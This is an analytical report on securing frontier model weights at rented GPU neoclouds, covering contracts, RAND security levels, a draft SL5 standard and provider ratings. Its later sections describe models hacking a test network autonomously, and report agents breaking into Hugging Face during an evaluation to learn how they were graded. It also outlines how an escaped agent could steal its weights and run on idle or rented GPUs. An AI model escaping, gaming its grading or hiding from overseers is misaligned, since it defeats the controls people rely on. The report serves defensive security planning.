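Leaving is expensive once a lab has signed. Anthropic owes the three hyperscalers $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, while its own customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

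Suppose a lab is halfway through training a trillion-parameter model on 100,000 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour, or $7.2 million a day. The lab discovers that other tenants can reach the management network, and the provider won't fix the problem. The lab's contract has two years left, and it must pay whether or not it uses the machines.

| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Find another 100,000 GPUs | Under 2 months to 16 months | Probably a higher rent |
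| Copy the latest checkpoint (12 terabytes) over a 400-gigabit link | 4 minutes | Negligible |
| Copy 10 petabytes of training data over the same link | 2.3 days | Up to $500,000 in transfer fees |
| Test the new cluster and get the run working on it | About 4 weeks | $202 million in rent |
| Pay off the old contract | None | $5.3 billion |

The waiting times come from Anthropic's own deals. SpaceX already had machines running, so Anthropic began receiving capacity in the month it signed. Anthropic signed with Nscale in August 2026 for a site that should open at the end of 2027. The four weeks of testing are an estimate, and a lab moving to a different make of chip would need much longer to adapt its code.

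The lab could keep training at the old site until the new one is ready, but its model would remain exposed until then. It could also recover some of the $5.3 billion by using the old cluster for work that isn't secret, such as processing public data.

The repair might require stopping the whole cluster for two hours, which would cost $600,000 in rent at these prices. Leaving would cost the lab thousands of times as much, so the provider has little reason to believe a threat to leave. But the provider still has to consider the lab's next contract. OpenAI expanded its deal with CoreWeave twice in the six months after signing, and each expansion gave OpenAI a new chance to make demands.

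A termination right would let the lab leave without further payment if the provider fails to repair a serious flaw within, say, 30 days. The lab would then avoid the $5.3 billion cost and lose mainly time and about $200 million. The right costs an honest provider almost nothing, because it applies only if the provider refuses to make repairs. A lab that doesn't ask for it at the start will find it much harder to get later.

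If the lab in this example could end its contract with 90 days' notice, it would owe at most $648 million. Either side can end Anthropic's SpaceX contracts this way, one from January 2027 and the other from March. But if SpaceX ended them, 90 days might not be long enough for Anthropic to find a replacement in a sold-out market. Anthropic also says its short-term compute costs significantly more than long-term compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links this higher cost to the company's loss that quarter.

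Labs can make switching providers easier before they need to do it. Anthropic has built software that spreads its work across several clouds and four kinds of chip, though it says this took years of significant investment. Serving a model is easier to move than training it, because each copy runs on a small group of servers and the lab can move a few copies at a time. Nanos and colleagues report that CoreWeave has licensed its version of Slurm to customers who run it on other companies' clusters, so at least those customers don't have to learn a new system when they move.

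### What large labs get

Frontier labs insist on bare-metal clusters, read-only access for the provider's staff, and zero-trust rules, under which every connection must be authenticated before it is trusted. According to Nanos and colleagues, the heads of security at newer AI labs are also joining the contract negotiations. The testers base these observations on conversations with people in the industry and do not name any lab or security chief.

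CoreWeave's product shows more concretely what big customers can get. Nanos and colleagues report that CoreWeave's engineers need the customer's approval for privileged access, and that a system records their sessions, including keystrokes. CoreWeave probably built some of its protections for large customers, such as the BMC gateway, at a customer's request. A smaller customer wouldn't usually need its own gateway to thousands of BMCs.

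Physical separation usually means renting a whole building or hall. When Anthropic signed with SpaceX in May 2026, it said it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, the older of the two data centers, in a deal for more than 300 megawatts, according to Verdict. No other tenant should have servers there, although SpaceX still runs the site. At Colossus II, where SpaceX has been training its own models, the separation depends on how SpaceX divides the building, which neither company seems to have described publicly.

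Customers may also use their influence to weaken security. CoreWeave's power users have complained about its restrictions, and engineers may want direct BMC access so they can restart a hung machine themselves. A large customer whose researchers want fewer restrictions can probably get the provider to loosen them. The lab's security chief needs to take part in negotiations, partly to stop the lab's own engineers from bargaining away protections.

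### What smaller labs get

CoreWeave rarely accepts short rentals, and it charges roughly 10% to 15% more than Nebius, Fluidstack, Crusoe, Lambda and Together for managed clusters. A cluster of 1,024 GPUs at $3 an hour costs $26.9 million a year, so a startup would pay a premium of about $2.7 million to $4 million, enough to hire seven to ten security engineers. It would be paying mainly for reliability and support, but also for whole servers and locked BMCs, which it might not have the leverage to get from a cheaper provider.

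Elsewhere, a small lab mostly has to accept the provider's standard design. The provider in the SemiAnalysis takeover case was slow to make repairs even though a well-known inference company was one of its tenants, which suggests that ordinary customers exert little pressure. Investors and prospective customers seem to have more influence, judging by the results when SemiAnalysis contacted them.

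A small lab will often do better by asking for evidence than by asking for changes. A provider that wouldn't redesign its network for a $27 million customer may still show which InfiniBand partitions the customer's servers belong to, since an engineer can look this up in minutes. If the provider refuses, the lab can take that into account before signing.

### What a lab can fix without the provider

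Even a lab with great bargaining power can't repair everything itself. The division below assumes a dedicated bare-metal cluster.

| Area | What the lab can do alone | What only the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the servers | Patch the kernel, GPU driver and container software | Patch the firmware of BMCs, switches and usually DPUs |
| Networks | Encrypt its own traffic where speed allows, and check which neighbors it can see | Set partitions and management keys, and isolate the management network |
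| Stored data | Encrypt checkpoints and keep the master keys elsewhere | Erase or destroy drives, and enforce access to shared storage |
| People | Limit its own staff and AI agents, and refuse logins to the provider's staff | Vet technicians, control the building and limit access to BMCs |
| Monitoring | Run its own dashboards and alarms | Restrict who can read the hardware measurements |

The lab can detect several faults that only the provider can repair, such as neighbors visible on the InfiniBand network or a BlueField card in the wrong mode. It can check for these on the first day, while it can still reject the cluster and the provider isn't earning anything from it. If the lab finds them after accepting the cluster, it can only file a support request.

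Encrypting checkpoints doesn't protect the weights while the servers are using them, so the lab can guard against a malicious technician or an intruder who controls a BMC only through the contract or by choosing another host.

### Do labs actually use their power for security?

The contract conditions that companies have made public are nearly all commercial. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on events such as a supplier finding financing, or give one side a right to end the deal. Anthropic may be able to cancel its $34.9 billion Lambda contract because Lambda missed a deadline for securing its lease, according to Patience. Nobody has reported a right to cancel after a failed security test. Companies seldom publish the security sections of their contracts, so labs may well have such a right, but outsiders can't count clauses they haven't seen as evidence.

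Lambda's missed deadline could still help Anthropic's security. Anthropic can walk away from the $34.9 billion contract, so it could ask for new terms in return for staying, including security requirements that it left out in August. It hasn't said whether it will seek new terms.

No frontier lab has publicly turned down a neocloud over security. The clearest refusal comes from Databricks, whose co-founder Patrick Wendell would trust only one of the providers he evaluated with customers' work. IDC (2026) attributes Anthropic's choice of SpaceX over CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius to its need for a single large block of power, buildings and GPUs. That explanation is slightly too simple, because Anthropic also rents from CoreWeave and later signed with Lambda, but it fits a market in which labs take whatever capacity they can get.

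Labs are also moving toward sites of their own. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic has agreed to lease chips in dedicated data centers, with payments of $125.2 billion over five years. Forlini reports that the prospectus cites cost and independence from suppliers that are also competitors. Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its business from what it rents. The second worry is about the confidentiality of business information more than the theft of weights.

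Dedicated sites would remove other tenants and give Anthropic more say over the hardware. But partner companies will supply the buildings and power and run the data centers day to day, so Anthropic will still depend on how those companies vet their technicians and guard the racks.

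## Whether training on neocloud hardware can meet high security levels for model weights

Whether a dedicated site protects a model well enough depends on who wants to steal it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out the usual scale of five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, security companies and AI labs. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and scored how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each class corresponds to a security level, and RAND assigns a defense to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use the method it stops.

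| Level | Attacker to stop | Rough size of the operation | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, days, $1,000 | Regular updates, multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, months, $1 million | Access to weights only through restricted software, sweeps for hidden devices, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of defense |
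| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, audited hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

Each level includes everything below it. RAND wrote the lists for labs and mostly doesn't say which duties fall on a hosting company. At SL1, RAND covers physical security by having the lab use a cloud provider's data centers. From SL3 up, suppliers must be as secure as the lab, and RAND extends this to the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners.

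Strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another, because a thief needs only one way in. The provider in the SemiAnalysis takeover case would fail even SL1 because its software was at least two years old. SL2 doesn't cover insider threats, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. In a rented cluster, insiders include the provider's technicians.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought a lab can't protect its weights unless at most a few dozen people have access to them, while others considered this limit unnecessary or impossible. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave, which some called an extremely useful defense and others called ineffective and harmful to normal work.

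### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn SL5, the top security level, into something a lab could build. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft of a standard, starts from a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the systems that handle weights sit in "weight enclaves", which run only code the lab has tested and signed, so researchers can't type commands there. A physical limit caps how much data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives. Each enclave stays within one building, which could make it impossible to train a single model across several sites.

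The building would follow US rules for rooms that hold top-secret intelligence, with radio shielding, no wireless devices and double-door entrances. Only people who have passed the strictest of five levels of vetting could enter without an escort, and they would always have to enter in pairs.

The Task Force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody can add shielding or new chip features on short notice. Labs are now signing contracts for neocloud sites that will open in 2027 and run into the 2030s. A building constructed without shielding will probably never reach SL5, so a lab that doesn't ask for shielding now is in effect ruling out SL5 at that site.

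The draft's acknowledgments include security chiefs at OpenAI and Fluidstack, a neocloud building sites for Anthropic, but this doesn't imply that they endorse it. The draft covers only measures with long lead times and nothing specific to misaligned AI.

Protecting the weights would still leave the lab's research methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal them and proposes a separate set of five security levels. Methods are harder to isolate than weights because they are spread across code, documents and what staff know, and a short conversation or a glance at a screen may be enough to steal them. On a rented cluster, the training code is on the same servers as the weights.

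### What governments require and what labs have promised

The US government is still writing standards. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) is a nonbinding July draft that responds to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda that NIST (2026) published for a workshop the same month includes talks on an SL3 standard from RAND and a data center framework from CAISI, the government's AI testing center. A written SL3 standard may therefore exist well before anyone is required to meet it.

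California requires large AI developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it causes death or injury.

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure adequately, with no exception for rented buildings. Under the accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, companies keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. They also have to defend at least against outside criminals and insiders, a standard close to SL3.

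Labs set out their own commitments in safety frameworks, which they revise often. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommends RAND's SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. The standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or states that single out the company. It therefore falls short of RAND's SL3 on insiders, the threat against which a rented site is weakest. Anthropic's policy addressed rented sites by requiring the company to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view that SL5 could not be reached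 without help from the national security community.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets its own "High" standard without tying it to RAND's levels. Meta's February 2025 framework commits the company to protecting its most dangerous models from theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which gives Meta a lot of discretion.

These promises apply to the weights, so a lab that copies its weights to a neocloud must protect them to the same standard there. Outsiders can't check whether it does, because labs don't publish which sites hold which models.

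### A dedicated cluster of 30,000 GPUs

Suppose a lab rents 30,000 GPUs on bare metal, in 3,750 new servers that no other customer uses, to train a model with a trillion parameters. At $3 per GPU-hour, the rent is about $790 million a year. The security levels in the table are estimates for a large, well-run neocloud on its usual terms and for an ordinary hyperscaler region. RAND offers its lists as guidance, and nobody certifies sites against them.

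| Measures | Who controls them | Better placed | Neocloud | Hyperscaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Provider or its landlord | Hyperscaler | SL2 | SL3 |
| Staff vetting | Each company for its own staff | Hyperscaler | SL2 | SL3 |
| Hardware supply | Provider, and Nvidia for the GPUs | Hyperscaler | SL2 | SL3 |
| Firmware | Provider | Hyperscaler | SL2 | SL3 |
| Network exits | Provider at the switches, lab on the servers | Neocloud, if the site is dedicated | SL3 | SL3 |
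| Weight encryption | Lab | About equal for stored weights | SL3 | SL3 |
| Monitoring | Split between them | Hyperscaler | SL2 | SL3 |

SL3 requires frequent physical sweeps for intruders and planted devices. A hyperscaler that owns its building can order these sweeps itself, but a neocloud that leases needs its landlord's agreement, and the lab has to send someone to check that they are done. The lab can close most of this gap through the contract, at a cost that is small compared with the rent.

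Technicians would be inside the racks most days. At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, the cluster would have about 15 unplanned interruptions a day, some of which would need repair by hand. The SL5 draft would require two vetted people on site at all times. Covering those 336 hours a week would take about a dozen employees, allowing for leave and illness. At $200,000 each, they would cost $2.4 million a year, or 0.3% of the rent.

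Knowing whom to trust is the harder problem. Thiergart and colleagues describe their vetting scheme as the closest feasible private equivalent to a government security clearance, but they don't know whether it is strong enough. Hyperscalers already run clouds for classified US government work with cleared staff, but those staff don't usually look after commercial GPU clusters.

A lab that pays for new servers can choose the manufacturer, ask for inspection reports, and avoid firmware left by earlier tenants. But SL4 requires a source code audit of every device, and a neocloud can't easily get one from Supermicro or Dell. Hyperscalers can audit the boards and security chips they design, but neither they nor neoclouds can audit the inside of an Nvidia GPU.

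A dedicated neocloud site can have an advantage in limiting outbound traffic. The limit has to be enforced outside the servers, where an intruder with root access can't switch it off. A lab that is the building's only customer can put its own gateway on every outgoing line, whereas in a hyperscaler's ordinary region, thousands of customers share the same lines.

The time needed to steal a model's weights is their size divided by the outbound bandwidth. Two terabytes of weights would take under half an hour to copy out at 10 gigabits per second, but 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second, long enough to give the lab a reasonable chance of noticing.

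A training cluster can operate under such a limit if it sends out little more than logs. Saving a 12-terabyte checkpoint elsewhere would take 111 days, however, so the lab would have to carry checkpoints out on encrypted drives. A cluster that serves the model needs much more outbound bandwidth. If it sends users 100 megabits of text a second, a thief who could hide the weights in that stream could extract them in less than two days. This explains some of the disagreement among RAND's experts, because a limit that barely affects training can make serving impractical.

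The gateway also has to cover the management and monitoring networks, which a provider normally connects to its own offices.

The lab can encrypt stored weights and keep the keys itself. At SL4, it must also protect the weights while the GPUs use them, through confidential computing where the technology allows. No provider has publicly demonstrated this on a frontier-scale training cluster.

The lab can monitor its operating systems, while the provider monitors the doors, the BMCs and the switches. If an intruder moves from a BMC into a server, neither can trace the whole route unless the provider sends its logs to the lab. The Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group that compared existing data center standards with what AI needs, warns that corporate network monitoring methods may not keep up with the traffic in an AI cluster, and that the cost of lost computing time complicates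 the decision to shut a system down. In this example, stopping the cluster for a day to investigate an alarm costs $2.16 million, so the lab should decide in advance who may do it.

The weakest row sets the overall level, which is SL2 on a neocloud's usual terms and SL3 at a hyperscaler. A large neocloud could plausibly reach SL3 too with a dedicated building, sweeps required by contract, vetted technicians, firmware checks and combined logs. SL4 looks out of reach for both. It needs four layers of protection, but only two stand between a dishonest neocloud technician and the weights: the locks and cameras, and the gateway that guards and records access to the BMCs.

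### AI models as attackers

RAND classifies attackers on the assumption that skill takes money and time to acquire, and AI is reducing both. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, the hardest it had built. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the designers modeled likely threats, reviewed the network's security and did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over.

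GPT-6.2 Astra hacked a network in all 12 of its runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions of the models refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

A GPU cloud differs from a company network, and AISI didn't test InfiniBand switches or BMCs. The models still have limits on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the firm's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category. Still, the mistakes SemiAnalysis found at neoclouds were much simpler than any AISI's designers would have left in place.

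RAND's SL2 attacker has $10,000 to spend, enough for about 60 attempts like GPT-6.2 Astra's at the median cost of $168 a run. The safeguards in the public versions are an obstacle, but a freely downloadable model has no operator to enforce any. AISI found that such models now trail the best ones in cyber skills by less than the six to ten months it measured in 2025, though it doesn't know whether they will match the best models' latest gains. The definitions of the levels can stay the same, but the measures for SL2 and SL3 have to get stronger, starting with faster patching.

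AI helps attackers much less with bribing a technician or opening a server than with remote hacking. It therefore raises the danger most at the lower security levels, where attackers work mainly over networks. It adds less to the threat from a determined state, which already has skilled hackers.

### Runaway agents looking for GPUs

Some attackers may want a neocloud's GPUs rather than the models on them. In September 2026, Ilya Sutskever warned that an escaped AI agent may want GPUs to run copies of itself. He advised neoclouds to strengthen their security substantially and asked companies with strong security models to help them, according to the software company MindStudio.

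Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe how hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation in mid-2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes such break-ins and break-outs, which have already occurred, from a full escape, which remains hypothetical.

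For a full escape, an agent would have to get its own weights out of the lab, obtain GPUs, start a copy on them and keep it running unnoticed. Obtaining the GPUs may be the easiest step. A trillion-parameter model fits on 16 GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each, about 0.05% of the cluster in the example. According to Nanos and colleagues, the monitoring system that exposed a whole provider's customers also showed that many of their GPUs were idle. An intruder with that access could look for idle machines to use unnoticed. An agent with a stolen payment card might be able to rent GPUs instead.

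The lab's best defense against a model escaping is to limit outbound network traffic, which also slows weight theft. A neocloud can't easily recognize an escaped model when it arrives, since customers load terabytes of weights every day. It can check who its customers are and raise an alarm when GPUs are running a job that no customer started. Most providers already collect the power and utilization data this alarm requires, and it would also recover lost rent.

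### Who could reach SL4 or SL5

The optimistic position is that a lab can reach the higher security levels on rented hardware if it is the only tenant, controls how data leaves and can verify the firmware. The SL5 draft doesn't require the lab to own the building, and companies that rent out data center space took part in the technical work on it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step.

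Whether training on neocloud hardware can meet high security levels depends heavily on whether the hardware can keep the host from accessing the weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation in Nvidia's widely used Blackwell GPUs relies on the CPU rather than the GPU, and that manufacturers don't defend against physical attacks. To get stronger protections, labs would have to influence chip designs years in advance.

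Others conclude that only infrastructure owned by a lab or a government can be secure enough. RAND expects reaching SL5 to likely require help from the national security community, and *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led the RAND study, calls for a national program. The best argument for this view is that governments can investigate an applicant's past and foreign contacts in ways a company can't. But that supports government involvement more than ownership. A lab that runs its own building replaces the host's technicians with its own, and has the same limited means of vetting them. Governments also hire contractors for this kind of work, and a neocloud could become one, as CoreWeave is trying to do with Leidos.

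Pessimists believe that nobody can reach SL5 yet. RAND said so in 2024, and the Task Force's own target is still at least a year away. A few of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, while others thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone. Public evidence can't settle this disagreement because, according to officials who spoke to RAND, the vast majority of such operations never become known. US intelligence agencies have lost secret hacking tools, which supports the pessimists' view.

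Training on neocloud hardware cannot meet SL5 today. SL4 seems achievable within a few years at a site that a lab designs for it from the start, regardless of who operates the site, if confidential computing works at the scale of a training cluster. The security provided under standard neocloud contracts falls far short of SL4.

A secure training site protects a model only while the weights stay there. Labs earn money by serving models to the public from many sites over the internet, and RAND says more research is needed before anyone can do that at SL5. A leader of the SL5 Task Force said in *Security*, a talk from May 2025, that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. If a lab trains a model at SL4 but serves it from a neocloud at SL2, thieves will target the neocloud.

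## Judging a provider from public information

A lab that serves its models from many sites can't send engineers to inspect every host, and investors and the customers of inference providers can't inspect any. They have to start from public information, which for a neocloud mostly means certificates, security bulletins, company filings and published ratings.

A public fact is useful if it is true of careful providers more often than careless ones. Suppose an outsider thinks a provider is equally likely to be careful or careless. Suppose also that 95% of careful providers and 80% of careless ones hold a SOC 2 Type II report (these shares are invented for the example). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a provider with the report is careful is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%, barely above the initial 50%. If the provider has no report, the probability falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or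 20%, so a missing report is much stronger evidence than a report.

Suppose that half of providers are careful, and that 60% of careful providers and 15% of careless ones publish a notice within a day of a serious flaw. A provider with such a notice then has an 80% chance of being careful. A careless provider could publish one that quickly too, but it would need someone watching for new flaws every day, which is a large part of being careful.

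### Nine signals in order of usefulness

The most informative signals come first. The order is a judgment, and neighboring rows are close.

| Signal | What it measures | How easily a provider can show it without the substance | How soon it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software versions on a rented machine | Patching of the parts a customer can see | Hard, except on a cluster prepared for testers | Days or weeks |
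| Detailed incident write-ups | How the provider detects, repairs and admits a failure | Hard, because affected customers can contradict it | A year or two |
| Dated security bulletins | How quickly the provider reacts to new flaws | Moderately hard, though it chooses which flaws to mention | Months |
| Government authorizations | Controls that an independent assessor tested | Hard, but the commercial service may differ | About a year without new reports |
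| SOC 2 and ISO certificates | Whether the provider follows its own list of controls | Easy with a narrow scope | A year |
| Securities filings | Oversight, material incidents, weak financial controls | Lying is risky, but vague wording is easy | A year |
| Customers' choices | Whether a buyer accepted the terms | Easy, since buyers often choose for capacity | Soon after signing, if the provider is growing fast |
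| Bug bounties | Whether outsiders have a reason to report flaws | Easy with low rewards or many exclusions | When the rules change |
| Job advertisements | Which staff the provider lacks | Easy, but companies rarely post them to impress customers | Months |

Software versions are at the top because a customer can check them without trusting the provider. The free tool from Nanos and colleagues does this in a few minutes and links each outdated program to the relevant security notice. It can't show how a provider manages firmware or designs its network. Providers can also fix problems just before a test. In 2025, Nanos and colleagues found that some were patching critical flaws they had only just learned about from SemiAnalysis's messages.

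Certificates rank in the middle because their value depends heavily on their scope. Hyperstack advertises a SOC 2 Type II report obtained by its parent company, NexGen Cloud, so a customer has to check that the report covers the GPU cloud. NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management* requires AI clouds to have a SOC 2 report on security, availability and confidentiality for all their services and data centers, but it accepts a Type I report, which is weaker than Type II.

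The age of the evidence also matters. A compliance page that Fluidstack published in 2025 offers a penetration test from October 2024. Showing the date is good practice because readers can then see that the test doesn't cover clusters built since.

Outsiders can easily miss a bug bounty, so not finding one is very weak evidence that a provider has none. Even specialists can overlook them. Nanos and colleagues knew of only one neocloud that pays for vulnerability reports, Together, but Hyperstack also advertises a bounty program with rewards.

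A famous customer is weaker evidence of a provider's security than it looks. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) mentions the trading firm Jane Street as a CoreWeave customer because such firms guard their algorithms closely, which is a reasonable point in CoreWeave's favor. But the article also reports that many companies have no security checklist for GPU clouds, because they expect the standard they know from hyperscalers. If a company has no checklist, its choice of a provider is not evidence that the provider is secure.

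### How ClusterMAX assigns its tiers

The best-known public rating of GPU clouds is SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX. *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* lists ten criteria: security, lifecycle (how easily customers can join, expand and leave), orchestration (mainly Slurm and Kubernetes), storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, pricing, partnerships and availability. SemiAnalysis runs its own jobs on each provider's machines, reads its documentation and interviews its customers. It then rates the provider Platinum, Gold, Silver or Bronze, or puts it in a lower category.

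The description contains no formula for combining the ten criteria. SemiAnalysis compares each provider with its competitors, so a provider can drop a tier without getting worse. Gold and Platinum providers stand out by offering features that others lack.

In ClusterMAX, security is mostly a minimum requirement. A provider without a basic certificate such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001 can be rated Underperforming, however fast its GPUs are. The 2025 criteria had only four security questions. The list has since become much more detailed, and vCluster's *ClusterMAX™ Criteria Guide* includes penetration tests, early access to patches and several InfiniBand keys. vCluster (2026) counts 142 criteria across all ten categories.

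The first edition, in March 2025, had nine criteria because it combined price and availability. SemiAnalysis planned to update the ratings every three to six months, but the second edition took more than seven months and the third more than ten, with a smaller update in between. The table shows the tiers of seven large providers. The March 2025 tiers come from Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*.

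| Provider | March 2025 | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Platinum | Platinum | Platinum |
| Nebius | Gold | Gold | Platinum |
| Oracle | Gold | Gold | Gold |
| Google Cloud | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
| Azure | Gold | Gold | Silver |
| Lambda | Silver | Silver | Silver |
| Crusoe | Gold | Gold | Bronze |

In version 3.0, Nanos and colleagues gave medals to 19 of the 77 providers they reviewed, down from 37 of 84 in the previous edition, because they had raised their standards. They put 15 more in a new "Participation Ribbon" tier below Bronze, for providers that do the bare minimum.

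The reasons for these moves were mostly commercial or technical. Nanos and colleagues credit Nebius with strong business decisions and consistently high prices. Scott reports that Nebius also impressed testers who deliberately caused a fault in one of its Nvidia racks. The system detected the fault immediately and restored the server in 8 hours and 40 minutes without human help, while other providers' racks of the same type needed manual repair.

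Before Crusoe fell, Nanos, Nishball and Patel warned in *Crusoe*, after the November 2025 round, that the company risked dropping to Silver because many of its best engineers were leaving and middle managers were slowing down releases. Some of those engineers may have looked after security, but the review is almost entirely about reliability and ease of use. Azure's outdated GPU driver may have counted against it in 2026.

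### Why a high tier is not a security grade

If the ten criteria counted equally, a provider that scored 4 out of 10 for security and 10 on everything else would average 9.4. A provider that scored 10 for security and 9 on everything else would average 9.1 and rank lower.

Some actual ratings also reflect factors other than security. In March 2025, Google was rated Bronze, below Lambda, although it already had its Titan security chips and years of experience in isolating customers from one another. Its rise to Gold in 18 months had much more to do with its GPU service than with any change in its security. In *Corvex*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel credit that provider with SOC 2 Type II, three ISO certificates and FedRAMP, but they rate it Unavailable because its machines were sold out when they wanted to test them.

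Version 3.0 also ranks only managed clusters. Nanos and colleagues write for a startup founder who has millions to spend on computing but has never run a fleet of servers. A frontier lab that rents bare metal and runs its own scheduler doesn't need most of what the ratings measure. It depends more on things the ratings barely cover, such as how the provider reflashes firmware and who can enter the building.

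A provider can also meet a criterion without being secure. One security criterion asks for "vCluster or similar isolation beyond container-based only". The provider in the SemiAnalysis takeover case used vCluster, but on servers that several customers shared, so it could have claimed to meet this criterion even though its customers could attack one another. The company that sells vCluster publishes a guide to achieving Gold with it.

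A Platinum rating is still some evidence of good security, though weak. Nanos and colleagues observe that the best providers deploy patches with the same system they use to set up new clusters. A provider with reliable automation is therefore more likely to be able to patch quickly.

Companies often treat ClusterMAX ratings as more than they are. Cisco (2026) advertises products that help neoclouds with "compliance with ClusterMAX, SOC2, ISO 27001", as if ClusterMAX were a security standard. CoreWeave's *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating* calls the company the only provider to earn Platinum "three years in a row". The three ratings fall within 18 months, and Nebius now has a Platinum rating as well. Crusoe's website still carried the announcement of its March 2025 Gold rating in 2026.

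Other rankings put the same companies in a different order. *AWS, Google, Oracle, Microsoft Top Gartner's Cloud AI Infrastructure List For 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the research firm Gartner named those four hyperscalers as leaders in July. Gartner called CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe "visionaries" and Lambda a niche player, which put Crusoe above Lambda. Two months later, SemiAnalysis ranked Crusoe below Lambda.

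### SemiAnalysis's interests

The first edition of ClusterMAX stated that no payment from SemiAnalysis's clients depended on the ratings. The statement doesn't cover investments held by the firm's staff, and Scott reports that its founder, Dylan Patel, has disclosed a personal investment in Fluidstack, without giving its size or date. Fluidstack entered the ratings at Gold in November 2025 and publicized the award. SemiAnalysis moved it to Unavailable in September 2026.

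The move makes it less likely that Patel's stake is raising Fluidstack's rating, although a provider in that category also avoids a low grade. Readers should somewhat discount the ratings of both Fluidstack and its direct competitors, since lower grades for competitors could help Fluidstack. A full disclosure would list the staff's holdings in every rated company.

The ratings also influence some customers' choice of provider, so a high rating and a long list of customers are not independent evidence. A founder of the startup Applied Compute says in SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ Quotes* that the rating system helps the company learn "who can actually run the hardware". Yet in 2025 Nanos and colleagues cited the nearly $400 billion in contracts signed by their highest-rated neoclouds as support for the system.

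### CoreWeave and Lambda from public pages

CoreWeave is listed on the stock market and Lambda is privately financed, so an outsider can find out much more about CoreWeave.

| Signal | CoreWeave | Lambda |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates | SOC 2 Type II; ISO 27001, 27017 and 27018 | SOC 2 Type II for security and availability |
| Government authorization | Announced in October 2025 that it would apply | No sign of an entry in May 2026 |
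| Bug bounty | None known | None known |
| Security bulletins | Three in July 2026, the newest two years old | Unclear |
| Incidents | States that it has had no material one | None known |
| Technical detail | Firmware attestation, isolated BMCs, network rules on DPUs | States that it has no logical access to customers' clusters |
| Filings | Annual report; material weaknesses in financial controls | No annual report |
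| Job advertisements | Still building its federal compliance team in 2025–26 | Unclear |
| Large customers | OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic | Microsoft, Anthropic |

Lambda's claim about logical access comes from a datasheet for its large clusters, updated in November 2025 (Lambda, 2025). Logical access means logging in through software rather than physically reaching the machine. The claim may well be true of the servers' operating systems, but somebody has to run the BMCs, so a lab should ask whether the claim covers them.

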